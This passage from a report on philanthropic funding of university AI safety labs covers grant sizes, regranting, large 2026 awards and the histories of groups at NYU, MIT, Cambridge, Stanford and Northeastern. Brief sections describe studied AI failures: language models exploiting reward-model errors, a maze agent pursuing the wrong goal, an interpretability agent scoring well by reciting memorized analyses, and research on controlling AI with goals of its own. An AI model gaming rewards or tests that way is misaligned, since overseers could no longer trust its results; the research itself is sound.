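Berkeley, Texas and Maryland received two-thirds of the money. Berkeley, which already had the flagship center, received the most grant money for separate labs. Steinhardt's computing grant accounts for most of Berkeley's lead, and the sample is so small that one more large award could change these shares considerably.

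The same individuals also reappear. Kang was on the 2022 list and received $1.3 million in two awards at the end of 2024 and in early 2025, around the time that Schmidt Sciences also funded him. The second award was for AI audits that use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company show that a claim about its model is true without revealing the model. An established record with the funder no doubt helps, but Kang also worked on benchmarks and audits, the subjects that Open Philanthropy's staff most wanted to support at the time.

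The median of the 14 awards is about $710,000, close to the 2022 average. Five of the seven awards from 2024 paid for benchmarks, the largest of which was $1.7 million for a cybersecurity test at Maryland. By spring 2025 the topics were more varied. Carnegie Mellon received $584,108 for a project on unlearning, and Good Ventures records another $484,000 to Michigan State for a project with the same title. Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model, and the difficulty is preventing users from easily restoring it.

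Open Philanthropy has also made awards well outside this range. It says it gave $2 million over two years to Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute, for AI safety research. At the lower end, its *Cornell University — AI Safety Research* lists $342,645 for Lionel Levine's work on alignment. The same page lists $133,402 for a project led by William Wang at Santa Barbara and $74,132 for benchmarks at Minnesota, which would barely pay for one student for a year at Liang's rate.

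A grant from late 2025 was of a more ordinary size. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announced $412,500 over two years for a team led by Poupart at Waterloo, with Ganapathi at Carleton University. They are studying software that coordinates several AI agents, for instance to process insurance claims. The team plans to collect examples of safe and unsafe behavior and train the software to infer the rules that separate them. This could be useful where nobody can write down every rule in advance, such as when judging which requests might expose private information.

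The Waterloo and Carleton grant is exactly $375,000 plus 10%, so it probably includes the maximum overhead. The Michigan State award and the $1.65 million for Texas are also round numbers plus 10%. After overhead, Waterloo and Carleton have $187,500 a year for two professors, their doctoral students and a postdoc. At the prices in the sample budget, that would cover the postdoc and one student, with about $40,000 left for everything else. The grant must therefore be paying for only part of the team, which makes it hard to tell later which results it funded.

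### Grants that reach labs through other organizations

Some of Open Philanthropy's money reaches university labs through nonprofits. Adam Gleave's FAR AI received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to make grants. FAR AI's *Grantmaking* lists four projects, all at universities. Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley is looking for ways to explain the decisions of AI systems that outperform people, using chess and Go, where machines already beat all human players. Wenbo Guo at Santa Barbara is building automated tests for attacks on language models. The other two recipients, Ashwinee Panda at Maryland and Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich, also work on making models harder to attack.

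FAR AI does not publish the size of these grants. If it spent all $12 million on awards the size of the 2022 average, it could fund about 17 labs. The grant could therefore be nearly as important to universities as the April 2022 round, but a database sorted by recipient lists all of the money as support for a nonprofit.

Critics who worry about a few grantmakers choosing everyone's topics have asked for this kind of regranting, in which someone other than the donor decides which labs to fund. But FAR AI also has limited capacity to evaluate proposals, and has considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong record. It planned to open public calls later. Until it does, regranting does little for a professor whom neither Open Philanthropy's staff nor these experts know. FAR AI isn't very independent of its donors either. Its principal supporters in 2025 included Coefficient Giving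 and Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) usually just handles some of the spending for labs that Open Philanthropy has already chosen. It received $59,400 alongside the grant to Anca Dragan's lab at Berkeley, and $30,000 in September 2024 for the Algorithmic Alignment Group, Hadfield-Menell's lab at MIT. These amounts are small and BERI did not choose the labs, so they are regranting only in a loose sense.

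Grants to a university can understate the support for its programs when some of the money goes to an outside organization. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* records $244,728 to the university for summer research fellowships. Its description gives a total of $380,800 for this grant and a paired grant to BERI, so BERI received $136,072, more than a third of the support for the program.

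### The large grants of 2026

Lab grants had hardly changed in size since 2022, but Coefficient Giving's largest awards grew much larger in 2026. Most of the grants over $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks are from this year. In August it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025, and it expected the total for the year to pass $1 billion.

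| Recipient | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | Not stated | Not known |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million | Two years | More than $35 million |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Three years | About $23 million |
| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | First $10 million | Not stated | Not known |

Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they have aims of their own, will receive as much each year as about 100 average labs from the 2022 round. Resolution's grant is nearly ten times the size of that entire round. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on how well the organization hires and how much computing it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, less time than a professor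 could expect to wait for a decision on a full proposal under the 2025 call.

None of the first three is a university group. The status of the institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist and professor at Toronto, is a little less clear. Jackson's *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* describes it as a nonprofit that Tsimerman founded in September 2026 with Andrew Critch of CHAI and that plans to hire dozens of theorists. The Logic reports that it will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. Neither mentions a university host, so the institute appears to be independent, although it will rely on universities for most of its people.

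The institute could still be a bargain for universities. Divided among 30 professors, $10 million is about $333,000 each, close to one year of an average award in 2022, although some of the money must be spent on setting up the institute. If a few of the visitors return home and start working on AI safety with their students, the grant will have helped create new labs without paying for them directly, though those labs would then need someone to fund the students.

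Resolution justifies its size much as one would justify a flagship center. It wants a critical mass of researchers working closely together, with plenty of computing and the shared goal of finding mathematically rigorous grounds for confidence that an AI system is safe. It believes that AI more capable than any person could arrive within a few years, and that theory will come too late if it keeps moving at "academic speed". It also plans to pay well above academic salaries. Open Philanthropy wanted some of the same benefits from CHAI in 2016, but it also expected a university center to make the subject respectable and train students. Resolution has less reason to care about either, because it thinks it may have only a few years.

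The people involved have changed approach as well. Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving and others from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, one of the broadest attempts to fund many research groups. That program had grown to £30 million, including a $7.5 million contribution announced in OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. According to Resolution, another founder, Daniel Murfet, had left a tenured post to work on alignment. Several founders had worked at Timaeus, a nonprofit that received $1,557,000 from Open Philanthropy in the period the 2025 list covers.

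The distributed model continues. Coefficient Giving funded Waterloo and Carleton in December 2025, and its statements about larger grants don't rule out smaller ones. Resolution plans to regrant a small part of its money to other researchers. But university labs now receive a smaller share of the funding. Universities did not receive all of the $157 million for technical safety in 2025. Even if they had, and received the same amount again in 2026, it would be less than 16% of the expected total.

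The amount university labs receive may still be growing even if their share is smaller. But Berger acknowledged that existing grantees and new organizations compete for grantmakers' time, and Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting proposals, even good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. Through its new Project Tailwind, it is looking for founders of ambitious projects, especially people at leading AI companies. The large grants could also draw away researchers the labs need. A new computer science PhD who once might have taken a postdoc on a professor's grant can now earn much more at one of these nonprofits and have more computing power.

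The large organizations are also more vulnerable if the donor stops funding them. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety, Dan Hendrycks's nonprofit, what it called an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations. A university bears some of the risk for a lab, as well as some of the overhead. A professor who loses a grant usually keeps a salary, an office and the ability to apply elsewhere, while an organization with one donor may have to close.

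Most project grants from the 2025 call were due to last two years or less, so many will end during 2027. By then Coefficient Giving will have to decide how much staff time to spend on renewing them.

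## The histories of five university groups

Some of the labs that Open Philanthropy funded in 2022 have outlasted their first grants, and two of them have lost the professor who started them. The histories of the groups at NYU, MIT, Cambridge, Stanford and Northeastern give some idea of what remains after a grant ends. These five universities employed eight of the 24 recipients Good Ventures names for the April 2022 round.

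### NYU's Alignment Research Group

Sam Bowman, who studies how computers process language, founded the group in 2022. In a post on the NYU website, he argued that language models were improving much faster than most academics admitted. He thought that another decade or so at the same pace could plausibly produce systems as good as people at most kinds of reasoning and planning, and that nobody would know how to supervise them reliably. He estimated that only a couple of hundred people were working on the problem, with about 0.1% as much money as was going into faster AI progress.

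Bowman attributed these worries to the models' progress and, to a lesser extent, to people he had met in the effective altruism movement after he began donating to charities unrelated to AI. Open Philanthropy's money doesn't seem to have caused them, but it helped him act on them.

He first planned something larger than a lab, a "CHAI-inspired research center", which he described in *NYU is hiring alignment-interested researchers!*, a notice on the Alignment Forum. It was to start with Open Philanthropy's support for a project on debate. By the time he announced the group, about a dozen researchers had joined and his claims were more modest. He described university labs as "mostly just labels for clusters of people within existing departments". He saw the name mainly as a signal that members would choose research relevant to the dangers of advanced AI.

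The debate project dealt with how people might supervise a model that knows more than they do. In a debate, two debaters who know a long story defend different answers to a question about it, and each quotes passages to expose the other's mistakes. Someone without time to read the story then has to choose an answer. This kind of supervision could work if the honest side usually wins, but it would fail when people most needed it if a skilled debater could often win with a wrong answer. Julian Michael, a research scientist at the university, has worked on debate as a way to train and test models, according to NYU Center for Data Science's *Julian Michael*.

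Bowman also planned experiments in which people must complete a task with help from an unreliable model that has knowledge they lack. Other projects would test whether a model trained to be truthful on easy questions stays truthful on hard ones, and how far a model's written reasoning can differ from its behavior.

The group benefited from a strong department. NYU's *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment*, a hiring notice for 2023, advertised access to more than 30 high-end GPUs, the processors that run AI models, "on a good day". The hire would lead or oversee projects, with help from more junior researchers, for at least $90,000 a year plus benefits. At that cost, an average award from 2022 would not cover much in New York. The renewable one-year appointment offered little security to someone taking on part of a professor's job.

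The group needed such a person because Bowman was already at Anthropic. He had warned applicants that he would be a less hands-on mentor for a year, apparently expecting to return. But his leave, which started in summer 2022, kept getting longer. On his university page, he wrote that it would last "through at least 2025" and that he still advised research at NYU but wasn't accepting new students. When someone suggested a New York organization to find staff and handle logistics for his planned group, Bowman replied that the group was "bottlenecked on things other than talent and outside support", which may have included his own time.

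The group survived largely because it had a second professor, He He, who had her own award from the 2022 round. Doctoral student Jacob Pfau, for example, started under both professors, and the NYU Center for Data Science page *Jacob Pfau* now lists He He as his adviser. Shi Feng, a postdoc whom both professors supervised, became an assistant professor at George Washington University.

It is less clear who leads the group now. In July, NYU (2026) named Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren as the group's leaders, but Bowman's website dates his leadership to 2022–24. His biography in Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* refers to the time "when I was active at NYU". Bowman may still have a formal role and give occasional advice while the other two run the group. He He and Ren are assistant professors, a rank that usually comes before tenure, so they have the most to lose by spending time on administration.

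The July notice announced an unrestricted gift of $25,000 from Microsoft, which had chosen the group for an alliance of outside researchers who test AI systems. The gift would support a doctoral student for about five months at the rate of Open Philanthropy's 2019 fellowships. The two awards from 2022 totaled about $1.4 million if each was of average size, and Open Philanthropy gave another $40,000 over three years through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) for a dataset Bowman was developing. Open Philanthropy also lists a $2,077,350 grant to NYU for a cybersecurity benchmark but doesn't name a professor. Counting that grant toward the alignment group would more than double the group's apparent support, but might be wrong.

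### MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group

Dylan Hadfield-Menell developed the off-switch game as a student at Berkeley with Russell, Dragan and Abbeel. CHAI (2021) reported his appointment as an assistant professor at MIT, where he set up the Algorithmic Alignment Group. The group says it is part of the larger Embodied Intelligence Group in MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

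In 2022 Dylan Hadfield-Menell received both an Open Philanthropy award and an AI2050 early career fellowship. According to Schmidt Sciences' page about him, the fellowship project is on AI systems that are unsure what people want. The range of goals such a system considers possible would change as its power to affect the world changes.

The range matters because such a machine uses Bayes' rule to update its belief in each possible goal according to how well that goal explains what people do: P(goal | evidence) is proportional to P(evidence | goal) × P(goal). If the machine starts by giving the correct goal a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. The machine could then become certain of a wrong goal and lose its reason to leave the off switch alone. Considering more goals as it becomes more powerful might keep it cautious when a mistake would do the most harm.

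The lab also moved well beyond this theory. The papers from 2022 in the Algorithmic Alignment Group's *Research* include work on contracts between AI agents, recommender systems and attacks on neural networks. From 2023, more papers dealt with language models, including how to find harmful behavior, remove dangerous knowledge and confirm its removal. A 2025 paper returned to assistance games, CHAI's founding idea. Hadfield-Menell began with the same theory as Russell but moved into language models more quickly. This is some evidence that separate labs broaden the range of research, even when their leaders trained in the same place.

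Much of the lab's work also depends on one researcher, Stephen Casper, an author of 20 of the 31 papers it lists for 2022 to 2025. If someone like that leaves, a small lab can lose much of its output even if it keeps its professor and funding.

Open Philanthropy's later support for the lab included $30,000 given through BERI in September 2024. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists the grant as covering three years and mentions earlier support in March 2024. At $10,000 a year, the grant would pay for incidental expenses but not for a student.

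Other parts of MIT received much more. Open Philanthropy gave Neil Thompson's lab $13.3 million over four years for research on AI trends, partly to hire staff. That is nearly ten times as much per year as an average lab award from 2022. MIT AI Alignment, a group for students researching AI risk, received $612,470 for operating costs and office space in December 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. The office gives students the kind of meeting place a flagship center might provide, and no single professor has to run it.

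Hadfield-Menell, now an associate professor, still runs this group. The other two groups with a single founder and a clear record up to 2026 are no longer run by their founders. He gets so many inquiries from prospective students that he asks them to fill out a form instead of emailing him.

### David Krueger's lab at Cambridge

David Krueger worked at Cambridge from 2021 to 2024. His lab started with much less equipment than Bowman's. A February 2021 grant summary, *David Krueger*, records $200,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund for computing. At the time, the lab had fewer than two GPUs per member, none of them state of the art. The fund hoped that a professor with a lab devoted to AI safety would provide a steady supply of new researchers.

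Open Philanthropy says that in April 2021 it added $250,000 over four years for Krueger's machine learning research, or $62,500 a year, about the cost of one doctoral student. Krueger was also among the recipients in the 2022 round, and Open Philanthropy gave BERI $140,050 for its work with him. The awards outside the 2022 round come to about $590,000. If his share of that round was average, the total is nearly $1.3 million.

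The lab's best-known experiment used a simple maze. *What is David Krueger working on?* describes how the researchers trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the agent still went to the top right. "Find the cheese" and "go to the top right" had earned the same reward during training, so the researchers could not tell from the agent's score which goal it had learned. Before this, researchers had mostly speculated that a capable system might pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. The maze agent is very different from a language model, but Schmidt Sciences made the same problem one of the main subjects of its 2026 call.

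Krueger, Thomas Coste, Usman Anwar and Robert Kirk studied training from human feedback. Developers often train a "reward model" to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train a language model to earn high scores from it. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The researchers trained several reward models and took into account either their disagreements or the lowest score. They used a larger model in place of human raters, and in some tests they made a quarter of its ratings wrong. When the system chose the best of several answers, their method improved results by up to 70%. The abstract appears in Mila's *David Scott Krueger*.

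Donors also supported some of the students directly, which makes a student less dependent on whether the professor stays. Open Philanthropy lists the Cambridge student Lauro Langosco among its fellowship recipients. Anwar had fellowships from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors*, and Open Philanthropy gave him another £5,000 for research with Krueger.

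Krueger's attention was divided even before he left, because in 2023 he became a research director on the founding team of what is now the UK AI Security Institute. In 2024 he moved to the University of Montreal and Mila, Bengio's institute. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to inform and organize the public about the risks of AI.

Unlike NYU's lab, the Cambridge lab had no second professor. Anwar was still listed as a Cambridge student on the 2024 mentors' list, but it isn't clear how many of the other students stayed there, moved with Krueger or found new supervisors. The four-year grant should have run until about April 2025, after Krueger's move, and Open Philanthropy's notice doesn't record what happened to the last payments. Fellowships and other supervisors may have let all the students finish, in which case the harm was small. But the steady supply of researchers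 that the Long-Term Future Fund had hoped for depended, at least at Cambridge, on Krueger staying in his job there.

Krueger continued his research. Schmidt Sciences' *David Krueger* lists him at Mila under its program on trustworthy AI, so he found another donor around the time he moved or afterward. He remains affiliated with CHAI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

### Stanford's separate labs

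Open Philanthropy has supported AI safety research at Stanford for longer than at the other four universities, beginning with Liang in 2017. It is hard to call the recipients a group, because Liang, Tatsunori Hashimoto, Chelsea Finn and Surya Ganguli each have their own lab. Hashimoto, Finn and Ganguli received awards in the 2022 round. Open Philanthropy also gave $153,820 for alignment research by professor Clark Barrett and student Scott Viteri.

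Barrett's award and Liang's grants total about $3.0 million. If the three awards from 2022 were of average size, the five professors received about $5.1 million, less than a third of what Open Philanthropy gave CHAI directly. The Stanford figure covers research in five labs but no shared staff, meetings or program.

Stanford has a Center for AI Safety, separate from Dan Hendrycks's nonprofit of the same name. The Stanford center doesn't appear in Open Philanthropy's notices for Barrett or the three 2022 recipients, and there is no sign that it coordinated their grants.

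Another Stanford organization, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, worked with BERI on MATS, a program that gives newcomers talks, workshops and mentors in alignment research. Open Philanthropy paid BERI $1,008,127 in three grants for the second group of participants, more than six times the award to Barrett and Viteri. The program was partly meant to introduce participants to alignment researchers in Berkeley, so Stanford's contribution partly strengthened the community around the existing center.

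Stanford therefore has several professors with AI safety grants rather than a group like NYU's. No single departure would end the research, but a student who wants to work on AI safety has to find a professor with a suitable project and persuade that professor to take them on.

### David Bau's lab at Northeastern

David Bau received only one grant in the 2022 round, but Open Philanthropy gave him another before the end of that year, worth $562,128 over two years, so the two grants overlapped. If the first was of average size for the round, his lab had about $627,000 a year from Open Philanthropy while both ran. At the cost per student of Liang's 2017 grant, that would support five or six students. Both grants had probably ended by late 2024, when there was less money for technical safety.

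The second grant came no more than eight months after the first, too early for most of the research to have produced results. Open Philanthropy seems to have been betting on Bau and on interpretability rather than rewarding the first grant's results.

Bau's research tries to explain the internal activity of language models, which a lab can't see if it can only send questions to a company's model. The work requires fully released models and enough computing power to run them. Free use of a company's model, which some grants include, would help a lab like Bau's less than one that tests how models behave.

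### Comparing the five

The main differences are in how many professors each university had and what happened when one of them left.

| University | Main professors | Donor support besides the 2022 round | Known size | Main subjects | What changed | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU | Bowman, He He, Ren | $40,000 through BERI; $25,000 from Microsoft | About a dozen at the start | Supervision, debate, truthfulness | Bowman went to Anthropic | Active, mainly under He He and Ren |
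| MIT | Hadfield-Menell | AI2050 fellowship; $30,000 through BERI | Not known | Language models, human feedback, groups of agents | Steady leadership | Active |
| Cambridge | Krueger | About $590,000 | Not known | Wrong goals, human feedback | Krueger moved to Montreal in 2024 | His research continues at Mila |
| Stanford | Liang, Hashimoto, Finn, Ganguli, Barrett | About $3.0 million | Five funded professors | Varies by lab | No shared leader to lose | Not known as a group |
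| Northeastern | Bau | $562,128 | Not known | Interpretability | A second grant in 2022 | Not known |

The amounts leave out the value of the AI2050 fellowship, Open Philanthropy's March 2024 support for the MIT lab, and most government money, so they are not complete budgets. They are also too uncertain to explain why one group lasted longer than another.

### When a professor leaves

NYU and Cambridge each lost a founder, but only NYU already had another professor supervising some of the founder's students. CHAI also lost much of the time of several founding professors to companies and other universities, but Russell kept the center together. In these cases, having another committed professor mattered more than whether the money went to a center or a lab. A donor could therefore reduce the risk of relying on one professor by funding two in the same department, as Open Philanthropy did at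 NYU in 2022, without paying for a center.

This wouldn't protect a group if two professors left together, or if a colleague didn't want to take over someone else's students or subject. But before making a grant, a donor can check for it more easily than predict whether a particular professor will stay.

Donors might not count Bowman's departure as a loss. He has led a research group on alignment and evaluation at Anthropic, with access to models that NYU could not build. If his work made those models safer, it may have done more good than another few years at the university. But NYU lost a professor who could take new students, and the public lost someone who could criticize AI companies from outside them. The university and its donors had helped build the reputation that made him worth hiring.

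Open Philanthropy probably knew about the risk. Bowman had already mentioned the Anthropic position in his hiring notice, and his founding post recommended jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. He admitted that some of the places he recommended were also doing some of the potentially most dangerous work, but he wanted their safety teams to succeed. It would therefore be unfair to treat every student who joins a company as a failure of the grant.

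Students also leave for AI companies. He He's three doctoral students who finished in 2024 went to Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. She advised two of them jointly with other professors, and her lab is broader than the alignment group, so their careers cannot be credited to the group's grants alone. Still, a lab loses its most experienced students just as they are ready to supervise others. Bowman offered to match industry pay for an exceptional candidate. A university might manage that for one or two hires but would struggle to do it for a whole lab.

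Governments also recruit from university labs. Krueger, for example, worked for the British institute. An academic who spends a year there may help establish tests that every company uses, but their students still need supervision during that year.

### Money that follows people

Several of these professors found funders besides Open Philanthropy. Bowman had money from the National Science Foundation and Google for collecting data, Hadfield-Menell and Krueger gained support from Schmidt Sciences, and Microsoft gave money to the NYU group. None of these labs appears to be as dependent on a single donor as CHAI, although the records are too incomplete to calculate each donor's share.

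It is hard to tell how much the first grants contributed to this. Hadfield-Menell received his fellowship in the same year as his Open Philanthropy award, so he can't have won the fellowship because of the lab's results under that award. Both donors may have recognized the same promising researcher. Krueger's support at Mila came later and could owe more to his work at Cambridge, but he would also have brought his earlier training and reputation to any application.

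These histories also suggest that the grants changed the professors' interests less than a donor might hope. Hadfield-Menell and Krueger already worked on alignment, and Bowman had other reasons for his concern. In such cases the grants mainly let people do more of what they wanted, by paying for students and equipment. That may be a more reliable effect than persuading somebody to change fields.

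Follow-on money mostly goes to individuals. A new funder can support a professor at Mila as easily as at Cambridge, which helps the research continue after a move but doesn't support the group left behind. A flagship center with a general grant can keep paying its staff when one of its professors leaves. A lab's project grant usually depends on the person who proposed it, so if that person leaves, the university, the professor and the donor have to decide what to do with the remaining money.

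Bowman also helped spread the funding by telling other language researchers, in his founding post, that Open Philanthropy and a few other funders were often willing to support big projects on AI safety, and by offering to advise applicants. Donors with small staffs benefit when professors recruit colleagues, but this kind of recruiting also makes the list of applicants depend partly on whom the existing grantees know.

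### An informal network

The labs receive separate grants but are closely connected. In 2023, Casper was first author of a survey of the problems with training AI from human feedback. His 31 coauthors included Hadfield-Menell from MIT, Krueger and his students Anwar and Langosco from Cambridge, Pfau from NYU, and Dragan, one of CHAI's founding professors. A center might have assembled much the same group.

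The next year, Hadfield-Menell, Krueger, Bau and 18 co-authors argued in a paper that outside auditors need more than "black-box" access to AI systems, which only lets them send questions and read the answers. With "white-box" access to a system's internal workings, auditors can design stronger attacks, interpret what the model is doing and adjust its training to see what changes. Documents about how a company built and tested the system also help them examine the development process. The paper also discusses physical and legal safeguards for giving outsiders this access. Krueger had worked on how training can go wrong and Bau on what happens inside a model, so each could contribute something the other's lab lacked.

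Krueger, Bau and Hadfield-Menell all received awards in the 2022 round, but there is no evidence that Open Philanthropy brought them together. Some of the connections came from Berkeley, where Hadfield-Menell had studied with Dragan. Mila's page also lists Krueger as a member of CHAI. If the separate labs worked together partly through connections made at CHAI, some of the credit belongs to the earlier, larger grant.

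Shared services from BERI also helped the labs. Good Ventures describes BERI's help for university groups as difficult or impossible to get through normal university channels, in a notice of $70,000 for the program's 2024 group of applicants. Open Philanthropy's known BERI awards for Bowman, Hadfield-Menell and Krueger total about $210,000, compared with about $3 million for CHAI, although the labs may have had other BERI support. Such services are a cheap way for a lab to get some of a center's practical benefits.

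By July 2022, BERI had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Part of the distributed model therefore depends on an organization that had received more from Tallinn than from Open Philanthropy, and this money would not appear in a search for grants to universities.

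Krueger is also a mentor at MATS, according to MATS's *David Krueger*, so he can work with newcomers who aren't his doctoral students. They can try safety research without first joining his lab, much as CHAI's interns can in Berkeley.

Surveys and position papers are probably the easiest research for an informal network to share, because each author can write a section without much money or equipment. A long experiment needs somebody to pay for the computing, decide what to do when results disappoint and keep working after a student graduates, and nobody in the network is obliged to do that for the others. The network also did not find a replacement for Krueger at Cambridge.

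### How far the five cases can be generalized

These five groups are easy to find because they have well-known leaders, public websites or repeated grants. A professor who took one award in 2022, wrote a few papers and went back to other research would be much harder to find. The sample therefore probably overstates how often a single grant leads to a lasting lab. It may also overstate how often professors leave, since famous researchers get more offers from companies and other universities.

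The 2022 round alone had 16 other recipients, many at universities with fewer safety researchers than Stanford or MIT. A grant might matter more there, because it could establish the subject on a campus where nobody else was working on it. Its effects might also be less likely to last, since no nearby colleague could take over the professor's students.

A fairer study would follow all 24 recipients and compare them with similar professors whom Open Philanthropy turned down. This comparison would show whether the grantees were more likely to have a safety lab in 2026, not only that some of them do. Open Philanthropy has not published its list of applicants.

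## What papers and careers show about results

Without such a comparison, outsiders have to judge the labs mostly by their papers and by what their students do next. Papers are easier to track because researchers usually thank their funders in the acknowledgments. Anyone can search these sections for a donor's name, see which authors it funded, and look for a matching grant. This works well for identifying who received money, but it is a poor way to learn what the money changed.

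### Tracing papers to grants

The broadest search of this kind covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 by title and abstract, and 2,328 were classified as AI safety. It then searched the text of those papers for the names of funders and safety organizations. Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgments of 120, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. No other philanthropic funder appeared nearly as often as Open Philanthropy, so either Schmidt Sciences wasn't on the list of names or few authors credited it.

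The 120 papers are about 5% of the total. Some probably came from nonprofits or from students with fellowships, which Open Philanthropy also supported. The search leaves out preprints and workshop papers, where much safety research appears, and can miss a credit deep in an appendix.

The donor's change of name makes the papers it funded harder to find. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, spring 2026) credits Coefficient Giving, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) credits Open Philanthropy, and *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) credits "Open Philanthropy/Good Ventures". A search for the new name alone would miss the last two. It would also miss a lab that received Open Philanthropy's money through FAR AI and thanked only FAR AI.

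A credit doesn't always identify a particular award, either. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* and another MIT paper, *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), give a number for their grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation but none for Open Philanthropy's. Both papers study how scientists use AI models, the 2025 one across half a million publications, rather than AI safety. They probably belong to the research on AI trends that Open Philanthropy funded at MIT. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) gives a number for one author's AI2050 fellowship, alongside awards from the National Science Foundation, the Moore Foundation and the Sloan Foundation. A reader can match that number to a single award, but can't tell how much of the paper the award paid for.

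Shared funding makes double counting almost unavoidable. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* lists Open Philanthropy, the Carl-Zeiss Foundation, Intel and Merck as funders of three of its authors. For their co-authors, it lists Google, the Humboldt Foundation, two Indian funding programs and a university computing center. If every sponsor counted the paper among its results, it would appear about ten times. Dividing the credit equally wouldn't be much better, because a small computing grant may have been what made an experiment possible.

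Papers also appear long after a grant begins. A new student has to learn the subject, run the experiments and write them up, and the big conferences accept only 20 to 30% of submissions, so many papers need more than one attempt. A two-year grant can easily end before its main results appear. Most of Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants from 2025 are too recent to have produced conference papers.

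### What some of the papers found

Interpretability was one of the four directions in the 2021 call and is the largest subject in the conference count, with 657 papers. Haklay and colleagues asked whether an AI agent can do some of this research and how to judge the quality of its work. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, one of the paper's eight authors, received funding in the 2022 round.

They asked the agent to explain circuits, the small sets of components that a language model uses for a particular task. One well-studied task is to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, researchers had traced the answer to 18 components in six groups and described what each group does. Analyses like this usually take several people a lot of time.

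The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 examples of a task and examined each component separately. It could, for instance, replace a component's output with its output on a different sentence and check whether the model's answer changed. In each round it wrote three to five possible explanations and chose experiments to test them. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's explanations matched those researchers had published for six tasks.

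The agent's analyses came fairly close to the human ones. But a much simpler system, which gave Claude one fixed batch of results to explain in a single pass, did about as well, so the agent's 6,382 tool calls added little. Haklay and colleagues also found weaknesses in the test. Claude seemed to have memorized at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial clues. Some of the human analyses were also doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but in 150 samples of varied text, that word received the most attention only 42% of the time.

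An agent could score well by repeating what people had already written, which is a useful warning for anyone who hopes to use AI to check AI. Haklay and colleagues proposed a different test that needs no human answers. It measures whether components with the same description can replace one another. They call it an initial step. Their preprint is dated March 2026, so others have had little time to build on it.

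The paper had many funders, including Coefficient Giving, which supported four of its eight authors. The eight work at the Technion, Northeastern, MIT and Boston University. The paper therefore can't be credited to a single donor or lab.

One of those four, Aaron Mueller, had earlier led a benchmark that other researchers have used. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods for finding circuits and for locating the concepts that a model computes with, on four tasks and five models. For locating concepts, a method in which researchers specify in advance what they are looking for did best. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's activity into readable features, did no better than the model's ordinary neurons. This negative result is valuable because many labs use sparse autoencoders.

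*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on MIB. Entrants found circuits more accurately by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose effects were unstable. They also improved substantially on earlier methods for locating concepts. The competition is better evidence of MIB's usefulness than a citation count, since other people spent time working with the benchmark.

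An acknowledgment from March 2026 shows that Mueller had Coefficient Giving's support by then. MIB came out 11 months earlier, so the acknowledgment doesn't show who paid for it and isn't enough to count MIB among Coefficient Giving's results.

Work on human feedback, another of the 2022 directions, is similarly hard to attribute. David Krueger and Usman Anwar, who worked together on reward models at Cambridge, between them received money from Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute.

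### Universities, companies and nonprofits

Counts of safety papers differ enormously because researchers disagree about what belongs in the field. *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022. The conference count includes only 114 papers from 2019 to 2022. ETO covers far more journals and conferences, but it also includes subjects such as algorithmic fairness and gender bias that the conference count puts in another category.

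| Count | What it includes | Period | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | A broad definition, worldwide, with an English title or abstract | 2017–2022 | About 30,000 |
| Strauss and colleagues | Safety and reliability of generative AI at six universities and five companies | January 2020–March 2025 | 795 university, 383 company |
| *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* | Safe AI development, companies only | Published by 2024 | 80 |
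| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 17 safety subjects at three conferences | 2019–mid-2026 | 2,328 |

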